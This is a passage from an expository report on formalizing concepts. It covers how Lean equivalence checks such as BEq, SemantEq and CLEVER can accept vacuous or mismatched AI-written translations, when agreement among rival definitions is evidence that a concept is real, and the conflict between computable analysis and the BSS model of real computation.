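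For example, the first section's definition of independence as unchanged conditional probabilities covers only values of X with positive probability. Suppose a translator forgets this restriction and writes conditional probability as a ratio. On paper, the ratio is undefined when a value of X has probability 0, so a reader would probably supply the missing restriction. In Lean, though, division by 0 gives 0, one of several such conventions that *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists. Every value of Y then has conditional probability 0 given an impossible value of X. Y's actual probabilities add up to 1, so under the translated definition, a variable with an impossible value is never independent of anything.

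Lean would still accept this definition. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this kind of mistake by an AI system a *semantic hallucination*. Trying to prove the translation equivalent to the product rule would expose the error, because the product rule can hold for variables with impossible values.

### Why a bare equivalence proof is too weak

Researchers call automatic translation into formal language *autoformalization*. They often grade a translation against a *reference*, a formal version written by a person. Comparing the two texts works badly because one claim has many correct formalizations. The natural test is whether the translation and the reference imply each other.

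Proving that two statements imply each other doesn't show that they say the same thing. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". We can prove that the first implies the second by ignoring the first and proving the second on its own, and the other direction works the same way. Two statements that we can disprove also pass the test, because a false assumption implies anything. A stronger prover makes the test worse, since it can prove more statements on their own.

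The equivalence theorems in earlier sections mostly avoid this problem because they are about definitions. "X and Y satisfy the product rule" is neither true nor false until we choose X and Y, so an equivalence proof must show that the definitions agree for every choice of X and Y. A complete statement leaves nothing to choose, so two complete statements are logically equivalent whenever both are true or both are false.

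### Restricting the proof

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, proposed a test called BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence). It extends definitional equality, which Lean checks by unfolding definitions and computing. Definitional equality is too strict by itself because, for a natural number $n$, it treats $n+0$ and $n$ as the same but not $0+n$ and $n$. BEq also allows a proof of each statement from the other. Each proof must use the other statement and may use only eleven of Lean's proof commands, one of which searches the library for a fact that completes the current step.

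Their example is about groups. (A group is a collection of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square.) The reference states that every finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the one that does nothing, that undoes itself. For the square, this is the half-turn. The translation replaces "even" with "leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2". To derive the translation from the reference:

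1. Assume the reference, without proving it.
2. Take any finite group whose size leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2.
3. Search the library for the fact that such a number is even.
4. Apply the reference to this group.

The reverse proof swaps the two descriptions of an even number. Neither proof shows why the element exists, because all the group theory comes from the statement being assumed. We would expect this if the two statements mean the same thing.

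Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs that experts had labeled, 70 of them as equivalent. We can work out these counts from the percentages they report.

| Test | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 70) | Other pairs accepted (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, with the best cutoff | 17 | 10 |
| Majority vote of 16 answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60 | 25 |
| Definitional equality | 8 | 0 |
| BEq | 51 | 0 |

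BEq accepted no wrong translations here, but it rejected 19 correct ones. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a translation is wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records such failures as inconclusive.

### Proofs that ignore what they assume

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) noted in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* that the library search can use other theorems, so it can count unrelated true statements as equivalent. They restricted the search to the other statement in the pair, but the resulting test accepted only 30.9% of correct translations in their benchmark. Adding a fixed list of proof strategies, in a version called BEq+, raised this to 48.3%.

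BEq+ still makes mistakes. In one pair that Li and colleagues describe, the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space (a space with a notion of distance) have disjoint open neighborhoods. The translation states only that two closed sets are disjoint if their intersection is empty, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepts the pair. To get from the translation to the reference, it applies a library theorem that proves the reference without using the translation.

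Li and colleagues' alternative, SemantEq, allows one statement to be turned into another only by rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, or weakening a claim. Their program then checks whether the finished proof depends on the assumed statement. On 1,303 pairs with their original labels, SemantEq accepted none of the 832 incorrect translations, while BEq+ accepted 8. Of the 471 correct translations, SemantEq accepted 242 and BEq+ accepted 230.

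Li and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write equivalence proofs. Under two of four prompts, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 pairs that don't make the same claim. An audit of the proofs rejected all of these, and under the best prompt the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. Its perfect record on the 104 pairs is limited evidence of its accuracy, because it could hardly have accepted 88 of them. People had originally labeled nearly all 104 equivalent, and Li and colleagues reviewed those 88 because their own tools had failed to accept them.

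A grader wants the equivalence proof to be shallow. For rival definitions of a concept, a shallow proof would be disappointing because it would suggest that one definition just reworded the other. Church and Kleene's proof that λ-definability and general recursiveness are equivalent was interesting because the two look so different.

SemantEq's result in such cases depends on which theorems the library contains. If the library has no theorem that two definitions are equivalent, SemantEq may treat a claim that uses one as different from a claim that uses the other. Once someone adds the theorem, SemantEq can rewrite one definition as the other, so it counts the claims as the same.

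### Specifications for programs

A specification defines which programs are correct, so comparing two specifications is similar to comparing two definitions of a concept. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 programming problems built around this comparison. Given an English description, an AI system must write a specification in Lean, then prove it equivalent to a reference specification that was hidden while it wrote. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

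In one problem, the program must add two integers, $x$ and $y$. To avoid giving away the program, the reference specification requires the result $r$ to satisfy $r - x - y = 0$. A model's specification required the program to return $x + y$, and a little algebra proves the two equivalent. In the first evaluation, with a limit of ten minutes per problem, this was the only problem that any system completed. No system proved more than three of its specifications equivalent to the references.

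Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reran the CLEVER benchmark with newer models, better tools and more time. The best system, based on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59 of the 161 problems and proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 67. The researchers also judged 80 of the reference specifications to be flawed. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

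In 15 of the flawed references, the mistake was writing "and" where the specification needed "if". Suppose a function $f$ on the integers should return $x+1$ whenever $x$ is positive. With this mistake, the specification requires that, for every $x$,

$$x > 0 \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = x+1.$$

No function can meet this, because it fails when $x$ is 0. Now suppose a second specification has the same mistake and also requires $x-1$ instead of $x+1$. No function meets that one either. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

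$$\forall f\,\big[(\forall x\; P(f,x)) \leftrightarrow (\forall x\; Q(f,x))\big],$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two specifications. Both sides are false for every $f$, so the theorem is true although the specifications describe different functions. This is the trap again, now with definitions that never apply. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude had proved two equivalences between specifications that no program could meet. One of their suggested fixes is to compare the specifications separately for each input. In our example, if $f(1) = 2$, the first condition holds at $x = 1$ and the second doesn't.

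Some other equivalence proofs succeeded on flawed entries because the model had made the same mistake as the reference.

### Several defensible readings

For another 13 problems, the reference was sound but no specification Claude wrote matched it, because the English description allowed more than one reading. The readings differed most often at the boundary of the permitted inputs. For example, if a request for the largest number in a list doesn't mention empty lists, one specification could allow any output for an empty list, while another could require 0. Garrabrant's definitions of observation disagreed over a similar question, about agents with no options.

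Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of a description, up to four per problem. Across the 80 problems with sound references, this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. Equivalence with one reference is a poor test of a translation if the informal description allows more than one formalization.

Flawed references are common elsewhere too. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 references in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics exercises. In *Sage* (2026), Lean certified that AI translations of 70 of 91 olympiad problems were equivalent to the human references. Eight of the other 21 failed because the references were defective or unfinished.

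Testing a specification on examples does not require a reference specification, but it can miss errors. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, yet excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. A program could therefore meet that specification and fail on every required input.

### What cheap proofs change

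Machine-checked proofs used to take a great deal of work. seL4, a verified operating system kernel, reportedly took more than 20 person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using AI coding agents to move a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

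People can trust such a proof without reading its 17 million lines, but someone still has to read the statement it proves. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's library before anyone had a proof.

Making proofs easier to produce should help with the concepts in this report, and the conversion between two kinds of natural latent is an early example. A group of AI agents could easily check the 56 possible one-way implications among eight definitions of observation, which would be a lot of work for one person. Agents could also test each small repair to a definition, or look for the weakest assumption under which two definitions agree. Readers of Garrabrant's proof had to find the null frame by hand, but Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that overlooked it.

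However, AI systems can reword a single definition in any number of ways and prove all the versions equivalent. The number of equivalent definitions is therefore little evidence that a concept is sound, unless people had separate reasons for proposing them. A correct Lean proof that the three definitions of independence are equivalent also wouldn't fix the coin machine case, where all three seem wrong.

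*Lean Atlas* describes a tool that reduces how much people have to review. Given a theorem, the tool keeps the definitions that can affect what the theorem means and discards anything that only the proof uses. For a theorem about agency or deception, it would keep the rival definitions, so people would still have to judge whether those definitions fit the concept.

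## When is agreement evidence that a concept is real?

Agreement among definitions is evidence that a concept is real to the extent that the agreement would be surprising if it weren't. When two people start from different ideas and their definitions pick out the same cases, the best explanation may be that both people found the same notion. Two wordings of one person's definition would be equivalent whether or not the concept was real. Even surprising agreement is stronger evidence that the definitions capture *some* natural notion than that they capture the one people had in mind.

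### What people use agreement for

Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*, distinguishes six things that people use confluence to support, and Chen's 2026 article develops the first three.

| Chen's term | What agreement is supposed to support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture heuristic | The next plausible definition will agree too | Post expected his 1936 definition to match recursiveness |
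| Rigor assurance | We could write out an informal proof formally | Textbooks describe algorithms in words |
| Coding invariance | A result doesn't depend on how we represent the objects | Reasonable ways of encoding a graph give the same class of quickly solvable problems |
| Joint-carving | The formalization is correct | The Church-Turing thesis |
| Remarkable coincidence | The notion is worth studying | Unrelated lines of work in set theory turn out to match |
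| Counterexample resistance | Attempts to enlarge the class fail | Letting a Turing machine toss coins gives it no new computable functions |

Only joint-carving is directly about whether a definition captures an informal concept. Coding invariance rules out a particular kind of mistake, which Chen illustrates with a 1993 definition of a quantum Turing machine that allowed any numbers in the machine's transition rules. Someone could hide the answers to uncomputable questions in the digits of those numbers, and other researchers proved that the machines could then decide sets at every level of uncomputability. The 1997 version allowed only numbers that a computer can calculate efficiently.

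Formal ideas can coincide remarkably even when no informal concept is involved. Set theorists proved that one hypothesis about infinite games is consistent exactly when another hypothesis, about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Peter Koellner took this kind of convergence as evidence that both lines of work were on the right track. Chen thinks it is a good reason to pursue them further, whether or not either hypothesis is true.

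A definition can survive several attempts to enlarge it and still be wrong, so its survival is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. In 1935 Rózsa Péter proved that adding two apparently stronger kinds of recursion to the primitive recursive functions produces no new functions. But that class leaves out Ackermann's function, which is computable, so it is too narrow to define computability.

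### How surprising was the agreement?

Let $C$ be the hypothesis that there is a single concept behind the definitions, and $A$ the discovery that they agree. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\neg C \mid A)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \neg C)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we start at even odds that there is a single concept, and think agreement is 80% likely if there is one. If agreement is 5% likely otherwise, the ratio is 16, and the probability of a single concept rises from 0.5 to about 0.94. If agreement is 60% likely otherwise, the ratio is only 4/3, and the probability rises to about 0.57. We invented these numbers, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but they illustrate how two correct equivalence proofs can differ greatly as evidence.

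"There is a single concept" could also mean either that the definitions capture the informal concept or that they all capture some other natural notion. If we assign equal prior probabilities to these two possibilities and to a third, that there is no single notion, and use the more favorable numbers above, we get the following.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of agreement | After |
|---|---|---|---|
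| The definitions capture the informal concept | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.485 |
| They capture a different natural notion | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.485 |
| There is no single notion behind them | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Agreement nearly rules out the last hypothesis but does not help distinguish between the other two. For example, the three definitions of independence capture a good notion, but it is the wrong one for anyone who wanted to define influence. This also helps explain why Gödel waited for Turing's analysis before accepting Church's thesis.

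### What makes agreement surprising

Rival definitions can agree for several ordinary reasons that don't depend on the concept being real. Each reason we can't rule out raises $P(A \mid \neg C)$, the probability of agreement without a real concept.

Agreement between definitions is weaker evidence if they have a common origin, as Garrabrant's eight definitions of observation do. Definitions by different authors can have the same problem, because the authors may share an aim, as causal decision theorists did with Newcomb's problem.

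The definitions may also rest on the same idea. Gödel's *constructible universe* is built in stages, each adding the sets that first-order logic can define from earlier ones. Juliette Kennedy, Menachem Magidor and Jouko Väänänen proved that replacing first-order logic with any of several stronger logics produces the same universe, and Kennedy suggested this was evidence for something like a Church-Turing thesis. Penelope Maddy doubted that the logics were as conceptually distinct, or as independently motivated, as the definitions of computability. Chen agrees, and compares the result to giving Turing machines extra information they could have computed anyway.

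A third explanation is that somebody adjusted the definitions until they matched. If we may revise a definition every time the proof fails, we will probably get agreement whatever the definitions are about. How much the agreement counts as evidence depends on how large the revision is and whether there is a reason for it besides making the proof work. The clause that repaired the theorem about observation affects only agents with no options, so the agreement about all other agents is still nearly as impressive.

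Unreported failures can do more damage. Suppose someone compares ten new definitions with an existing one, and we hear only that at least one of them matched. If there is no single concept and each has an independent 5% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If there is a single concept and each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a match, at least one match in ten attempts is almost certain. Someone who starts at even odds and knows about all ten attempts should end up at about 0.71, while someone who thinks there was only one will end up at 0.94. If nine of the ten failed, the full record would be strong evidence against a single concept on these numbers. Knowing the full record matters more now that AI systems can produce definitions and equivalence proofs with little effort.

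Finally, the agreement may be trivial. Wentworth's proof that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing description length takes a few lines, because he builds the code from the utilities. The theorem is still useful, but the agreement needs no further explanation.

Agreement can be hard to prove without being surprising. Set theorists who study how hard it is to classify mathematical objects have to represent each object, such as a metric space, as a point in some larger space. Su Gao, whom Chen quotes, says that different natural ways of doing this always turn out to be equivalent, although the proofs can be hard. Gao considers such proofs largely irrelevant to understanding the classification problems. Researchers already expected the agreement, so proving it changes few minds. The best measure of surprise would be what informed people predicted before they saw a proof, but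 hardly anyone records those predictions.

### Do the definitions have to be independent?

Philosophers of science discuss a similar question about experiments and models. In a 1981 essay reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), William Wimsatt calls a result *robust* if we can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent. If each of $m$ methods has probability $p$ of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that they are all wrong is $p^m$. For three methods that are each wrong 10% of the time, this is 0.1%.

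Wimsatt also warns of *illusory* robustness, which occurs when people wrongly assume that their methods are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three methods share a flaw that makes them fail together. The probability that all three fail is then about 5.1%, and adding more methods with the same possible flaw can never bring it below 5%. For definitions, shared mistakes are the main worry, because independent mistakes are even less likely to explain agreement when the definitions would have to be wrong about exactly the same cases.

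The biologist Richard Levins had recommended a similar strategy for models. He argued that if several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that such models aren't independent, since Levins required them to share a biological assumption. Deriving a result a second time doesn't add an observation, and according to *Robustness Analysis*, Orzack and Sober also regarded the practice as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

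This objection applies even more directly to equivalence theorems, which follow from the definitions alone. In standard probability theory every theorem has probability 1, so agreement could never be surprising. The probabilities in the likelihood argument therefore have to describe the beliefs of people who don't yet know whether the definitions agree. This is a reasonable way to think about mathematicians, but the argument then uses the form of Bayes' theorem without all of its usual justification.

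Another reply doesn't depend on surprise. *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (Lehtinen 2015) argues that robustness can strengthen the support a result gets from existing evidence by showing that the result depends on well-confirmed assumptions and not on disconfirmed ones. An equivalence theorem can also extend existing evidence from one definition to another. Kleene had tested λ-definability on many functions, and Turing had analyzed what a person following rules can do. Once Turing's machines and the λ-calculus were known to define the same functions, each kind of evidence supported both definitions.

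Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the unusual shape of that species' pollen was the cause, but pollen from other plants moved too. Then he tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved, which counted against the idea that a vital force caused the motion. These experiments were far from independent, since seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that another will. Each was useful because a rival explanation predicted that the particles would not move.

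By this standard, a new definition that agrees with earlier ones adds evidence that the concept is real if it would probably have disagreed had the earlier ones agreed for some other reason. After Church and Kleene proved λ-definability and general recursiveness equivalent, one might have suspected that the two agreed only because both work by rewriting expressions. A definition based on a machine moving along a tape was a good test of that suspicion, whereas another version of the λ-calculus would have been a poor one. Kleene cited the agreement between versions of the λ-calculus as evidence, but gave it less weight.

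### Analyzing the concept directly

We can't tell from agreement whether the definitions capture the intended concept or a different natural notion, so we need other evidence, such as an argument that starts from the informal concept, as Turing's did. Chen compares this to the history of atoms. According to Maddy, different methods of calculating atomic weights already agreed by 1860, but this didn't establish that atoms existed. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin used thirteen methods to obtain consistent values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. But he also confirmed Einstein's predictions about the motion of visible grains suspended in liquid. Maddy thinks this was a new type of evidence, and not just more agreement.

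The comparison is limited because Perrin could check predictions against moving grains, while a conceptual analysis can be checked only against our judgments about the concept. Garrabrant also started from an analysis, and people who can't accept that a bystander with only one option observes everything will reject it, however good the proofs are.

### Squeezing an informal concept

Kreisel, who had asked what rules out a systematic error, gave an argument in 1967 that rules one out for the informal concept of logical validity. A sentence is valid if it is true whatever its nonlogical words mean and whatever things it is about. For sentences of first-order logic, validity has two standard formalizations, derivability in a certain proof system and truth in every structure that set theory can describe. Kreisel's argument has three steps.

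1. Every derivable sentence is valid, because the axioms are valid and the rules never lead from valid sentences to an invalid one.
2. Every valid sentence is true in every set-theoretic structure, because those structures are among the things the sentence could be about.
3. Every sentence that is true in every set-theoretic structure is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

We can write the argument as a loop:

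$$\text{derivable} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{valid} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{true in every structure} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{derivable}.$$

All three therefore have the same extension. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because the collection of all sets is too big to be a set. A sentence might have been true in every set-theoretic structure and yet false about the sets as a whole.

This is called a *squeezing argument*, because the informal concept is trapped between two formal ones. We only have to accept that derivability isn't too broad and that truth in every structure isn't too narrow, not that either formalization is correct. If the two agreed on a wrong answer, that answer would be too broad or too narrow, which would contradict one of these assumptions.

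As with Kripke's argument about computability, someone can still reject the premises that connect the informal concept to the formal ones. But two one-way claims are easier to accept than an exact match. The argument also covers only sentences of first-order logic, so the concept it applies to is already partly refined. For second-order logic, which can also generalize about properties, the third step fails under the standard interpretation because no proof system is complete.

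We can see Turing's analysis as one side of a squeeze. Everyone agrees that a Turing machine program is an effective method, so Turing's definition isn't too broad. His five constraints are meant to show that it isn't too narrow either.

Garrabrant's definitions can't be used to squeeze observation in this way. They seem too broad, because they count the bystander as observing, and too narrow, because they exclude a person who can see the rain and also stop it. All eight are equivalent, so they share both problems, and none can serve as the sufficient condition or the necessary condition that the argument needs.

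A partial squeeze is sometimes possible. Suppose we accept that anything that has a high MEG score and would adapt to changes is an agent, and that every agent meets at least one of these two conditions. Then the mouse that relearns when the ice changes is an agent because it meets both, and the device that chooses at random isn't because it meets neither. The thermostat has a high MEG score but wouldn't adapt, so its status remains open.

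### Wentworth's "True Names"

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth proposes a more practical test. He calls a mathematical formulation the *True Name* of a concept if it keeps working when someone optimizes hard against it. Most measures fail this test. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory was rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, it made huge, useless ones. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Wentworth thinks alignment needs True Names for concepts such as optimization and goals, because powerful AI systems will optimize very hard.

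His main example uses two definitions from the first section. Suppose engineers want to prevent a device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals. If they only ensure that the signals have zero *correlation* with the secrets, an adversary may still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. No analysis of the signals alone will reveal anything about the secrets if the two have zero *mutual information*.

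The phrase "of the signals alone" is important. Suppose the secret and the device's electricity use are independent random bits, and the radio signal shows only whether they match. The signal has zero mutual information with the secret, but anyone who also measures the electricity use can work out the secret. The definition of independence is fine here, but the engineers applied it to the secret and the radio signal when they should have applied it to the secret and everything the adversary could observe.

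It might seem that any imperfect measure must eventually fail under enough pressure. Wentworth replies that approximation isn't the problem, as long as the approximation is good everywhere. If a measure $v$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true value $u$, let $x_v$ be the option that maximizes $v$ and $x_u$ the one that maximizes $u$. Then

$$u(x_v) \;\ge\; v(x_v) - \epsilon \;\ge\; v(x_u) - \epsilon \;\ge\; u(x_u) - 2\epsilon,$$

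so optimizing the measure costs at most $2\epsilon$. Goodhart's law causes serious trouble when a measure is accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in the unusual ones that optimization finds.

Definitions pass or fail this test together if they are equivalent over all the cases that optimization can reach. The test therefore can't help us choose between the product rule and zero mutual information, but it gives a reason to prefer either to zero correlation. It can also reveal a flaw in a definition that has no equivalent rival. For example, if we allow any goal, every deterministic system can get the maximum MEG score.

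Garrabrant mostly agreed with Wentworth, but thought that surviving optimization pressure was a consequence of being a True Name, not the definition of one. He compared defining True Names this way to defining inertia as being robust to people pushing. Wentworth accepted this, though he thought survival might still be a sufficient condition for being a True Name. In practice, we see only that a definition has survived so far, and a stronger optimizer might still break it.

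Wentworth's "acid test" is instead to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies a definition also has the other properties we expect of the concept. He adds that robust relations between *different* concepts are one of the main signs that we have the right definitions. For example, we trust the modern definition of force largely because force equals mass times acceleration in so many experiments.

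A one-way implication can pass this test. We expect a capable agent to know something about its environment, and Richens and colleagues proved this under their assumptions. The converse is false, but we didn't expect it to be true. Several theorems of this kind could be better evidence that a concept like agency is real than a proof that two definitions of it are equivalent.

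## What does it mean when the proof fails?

Failing to prove two definitions equivalent means very little by itself, because they may still be equivalent. A counterexample proves that they aren't, but definitions can differ for many reasons, from a careless treatment of empty cases to the lack of any concept worth defining. We usually need further results to find out which reason applies.

Two conjectured equivalences from earlier sections were open at the start of 2026. Liu and Meng then refuted the one about randomness with a counterexample, while Lorell proved the one about natural latents. If anything, the conjecture about latents had looked less promising because its published proof contained an invalid step, but a flawed proof doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

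### Why definitions differ

The least serious counterexamples are degenerate cases. For example, an agent with no options was a counterexample to Garrabrant's theorem about observation, and adding a clause about such agents fixed the theorem. To confirm that a counterexample is merely degenerate, we have to prove that the definitions agree about everything else. If we find another counterexample each time we exclude one, the definitions disagree about more than extreme cases.

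The definitions may instead be equivalent only under an extra assumption. Causal and evidential value, for example, agree whenever an act gives no evidence about things it can't affect. Proving the definitions equivalent under such an assumption confirms this, but we should also check how many ordinary cases meet the assumption. If few do, the definitions still disagree in most of the cases we wanted them for.

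Sometimes we can prove that one definition implies the other and find a counterexample to the converse. The first definition is then stricter, and the cases that satisfy only the second may show which is wrong. For example, Ackermann's function is computable but not primitive recursive, which showed that primitive recursion was too narrow a definition of computability. It is less clear which definition is wrong when a sequence is random under one definition but not under a stricter one.

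Definitions that agree about exact cases can disagree about approximate ones, as Garrabrant expected for observation. To rule this out, we must prove that any case within $\epsilon$ of meeting one definition is within some $\delta$ of meeting the other, where $\delta$ shrinks to 0 as $\epsilon$ does. Lorell's theorem gives such a bound. To prove that the definitions disagree about approximate cases, we need a sequence of cases that come ever closer to meeting one definition but stay at least a fixed distance from meeting the other.

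The definitions may also depend on an unstated choice, such as the reference frame that Abel and colleagues describe for agency. We can test this by making the choice explicit and checking whether the definitions agree whenever both use the same one. By this test, an unstated choice doesn't fully explain the disagreement about whether a thermostat is an agent.

A concept may also split into several stable ones. The evidence is that its definitions fall into groups, with equivalence theorems within each group and counterexamples between groups. Randomness splits this way into Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr randomness.

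Finally, there may be no concept worth defining. No theorem can prove this, since the next definition might succeed. The best evidence would be a long record in which every small change to a definition changed its extension, no version kept reappearing, and nobody proved anything useful about any of them.

### Two ways to compute with real numbers

Computability is a good test of this classification. The definitions from the 1930s agree about functions on whole numbers, but most real numbers have infinitely many digits, so no program can read one in full. Researchers have dealt with this in two incompatible ways.

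*Computable analysis* uses approximations. Braverman and Cook call it the bit model in *Computing over the Reals*. To compute $f(x)$, we first choose a precision $n$. The program may read $x$ to within $2^{-m}$, for any $m$, and must return a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of $f(x)$.

Their main example is $e^x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, which is the sum of the infinite series $1 + x + x^2/2! + x^3/3! + \dots$. If $n$ is at least 4, the program can ask for an approximation to $x$ within $2^{-(n+4)}$ and add up the first $n+1$ terms. Stopping the series there causes an error below $2^{-(n+1)}$. Using an approximation to $x$ and rounding the arithmetic each cause an error below $2^{-(n+2)}$. The total is therefore below

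$$2^{-(n+1)} + 2^{-(n+2)} + 2^{-(n+2)} = 2^{-n}.$$

But no program of this kind can test whether a number is 0. Suppose one could. We give it the number 0 and answer every request for an approximation with 0. It must eventually report that the number is 0, having requested no precision finer than some $2^{-m}$. But 0 is also a correct answer to all of those requests if the number is really $2^{-(m+1)}$, so the program would give the same report for that number and be wrong. For a similar reason, every function that is computable in this sense is continuous, so even the step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others is not computable.

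The other approach is the *Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) model*, which Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced in 1989. A BSS machine stores an exact real number in a single memory cell. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide or compare two such numbers in one step, and its program may include a finite number of real constants. Testing for 0 takes one step, but no BSS machine can compute $e^x$, even for $x$ between 0 and 1:

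1. If we fix the result of every comparison the machine makes, its output is a fixed rational function of $x$, meaning one polynomial divided by another.
2. A run that halts makes finitely many comparisons, so there are only countably many possible patterns of results.
3. There are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, so infinitely many of them must produce the same pattern.
4. If the machine computed $e^x$, then $e^x$ would equal one rational function at infinitely many points. But it can equal any given rational function at only finitely many.

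| Task | Computable analysis | BSS model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute $x^2$ | Yes | Yes |
| Compute $e^x$ or $\sqrt{x}$ | Yes | No |
| Test whether $x$ is 0 | No | Yes |
| Compute the step function | No | Yes |
| Output a constant whose digits encode which programs halt | No | Yes |

### What each model is good for

Each model has defenders who consider it the right foundation for scientific computing. In *Computing over the Reals* (an earlier article with the same main title as Braverman and Cook's), Blum argues that a theory based on 0s and 1s is "fundamentally inadequate" for this purpose, because most algorithms scientists use work with real numbers. Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero is a typical example. It is a short sequence of arithmetic operations, and rewriting it as operations on bits would hide its structure.

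Braverman and Cook object that the limits of BSS machines tell us little about practical computing. Provably, no BSS machine can decide which points belong to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. But no BSS machine can decide which points lie on the graph of $e^x$ either, and any computer can draw that graph as precisely as we like. By contrast, if someone proved that the Mandelbrot set was uncomputable in the bit model, we would know that programs that seem to draw it must get some detail wrong.

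Papayannopoulos, in *Unrealistic Models for Realistic Computations*, argues that the choice between computable analysis and the BSS model depends on the purpose. Computable analysis better describes what anyone could compute in principle by following rules. The BSS model is often better for comparing algorithms for ordinary computers. These computers store every number in a fixed amount of space, so it makes sense to count operations instead of digits. This works if small errors in the input don't greatly change the answer. The BSS model may also suit analog hardware. *Inverse Problems Are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022) proves that BSS machines can solve a class of problems about reconstructing a signal from measurements.

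### Diagnosing the disagreement

The counterexamples, $e^x$ and a test for 0, are ordinary functions, not degenerate cases. Neither definition implies the other, because each model can compute a function that the other can't.

A missing assumption explains part of the disagreement. Braverman, in *On the Complexity of Real Functions*, makes three changes to the BSS model:

- The constants in a program must be computable numbers. Otherwise a single constant can contain the answers to an uncomputable problem.
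- The machine may make an error of up to $\epsilon$, which the user chooses. It can then compute $e^x$ by adding up enough terms of the series.
- There must be a computable limit on the running time for each $\epsilon$.

The third change excludes sets that a BSS machine can decide but nobody can draw. Braverman's example is a square divided into columns, one for each computer program, and into rows that get thinner toward the bottom edge. We fill in the rectangle in column $i$ and row $j$ if program $i$ halts after exactly $j$ steps. To check a point inside that rectangle, a machine only has to run program $i$ for $j$ steps. But to draw the bottom of column $i$, we would need to know whether program $i$ ever halts.

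Braverman proves that, with all three changes, the same bounded sets are computable in both models. The computable functions still differ, because only the modified machines can compute the step function.

Tucker and Zucker prove a broader equivalence between exact and approximate models, under certain conditions. In a mailing-list post, *computing over the reals*, Zucker (2006) explains that, unlike the BSS model, their exact model has only continuous basic operations. To keep them continuous, they let some operations be undefined for certain inputs or have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a test for whether a number is positive or negative might give no answer at 0. This shows that much of the disagreement between the BSS model and approximate models comes from discontinuous operations such as exact comparisons. But those comparisons made the BSS model attractive, so people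 who want them won't regard a model without them as a repair.

The BSS model also involves an unstated choice of basic operations. Neumann and Pauly (2016) point out in *A topological view on algebraic computation models* that what a BSS machine can compute depends on this choice. Adding division, square roots, exponentials or a test for which of two numbers is larger changes the class of computable functions. Computable analysis is more stable, since several separately developed versions of it are equivalent. We could add $e^x$ to the BSS list, but there would always be another function to add. *A recursion theoretic foundation of computation over real numbers* (2020) goes further and lets BSS-style machines call any function that is computable in computable analysis. These machines can do more than either original model, but combining two definitions doesn't show that they were about the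 same concept.

The two models agree again about sufficiently hard problems. Some problems can't be solved directly, but their answers can be reached by taking a limit of computable results, or a limit of such limits. Neumann and Pauly prove that if a problem needs at least two successive limits in either model, it needs the same number in the other.

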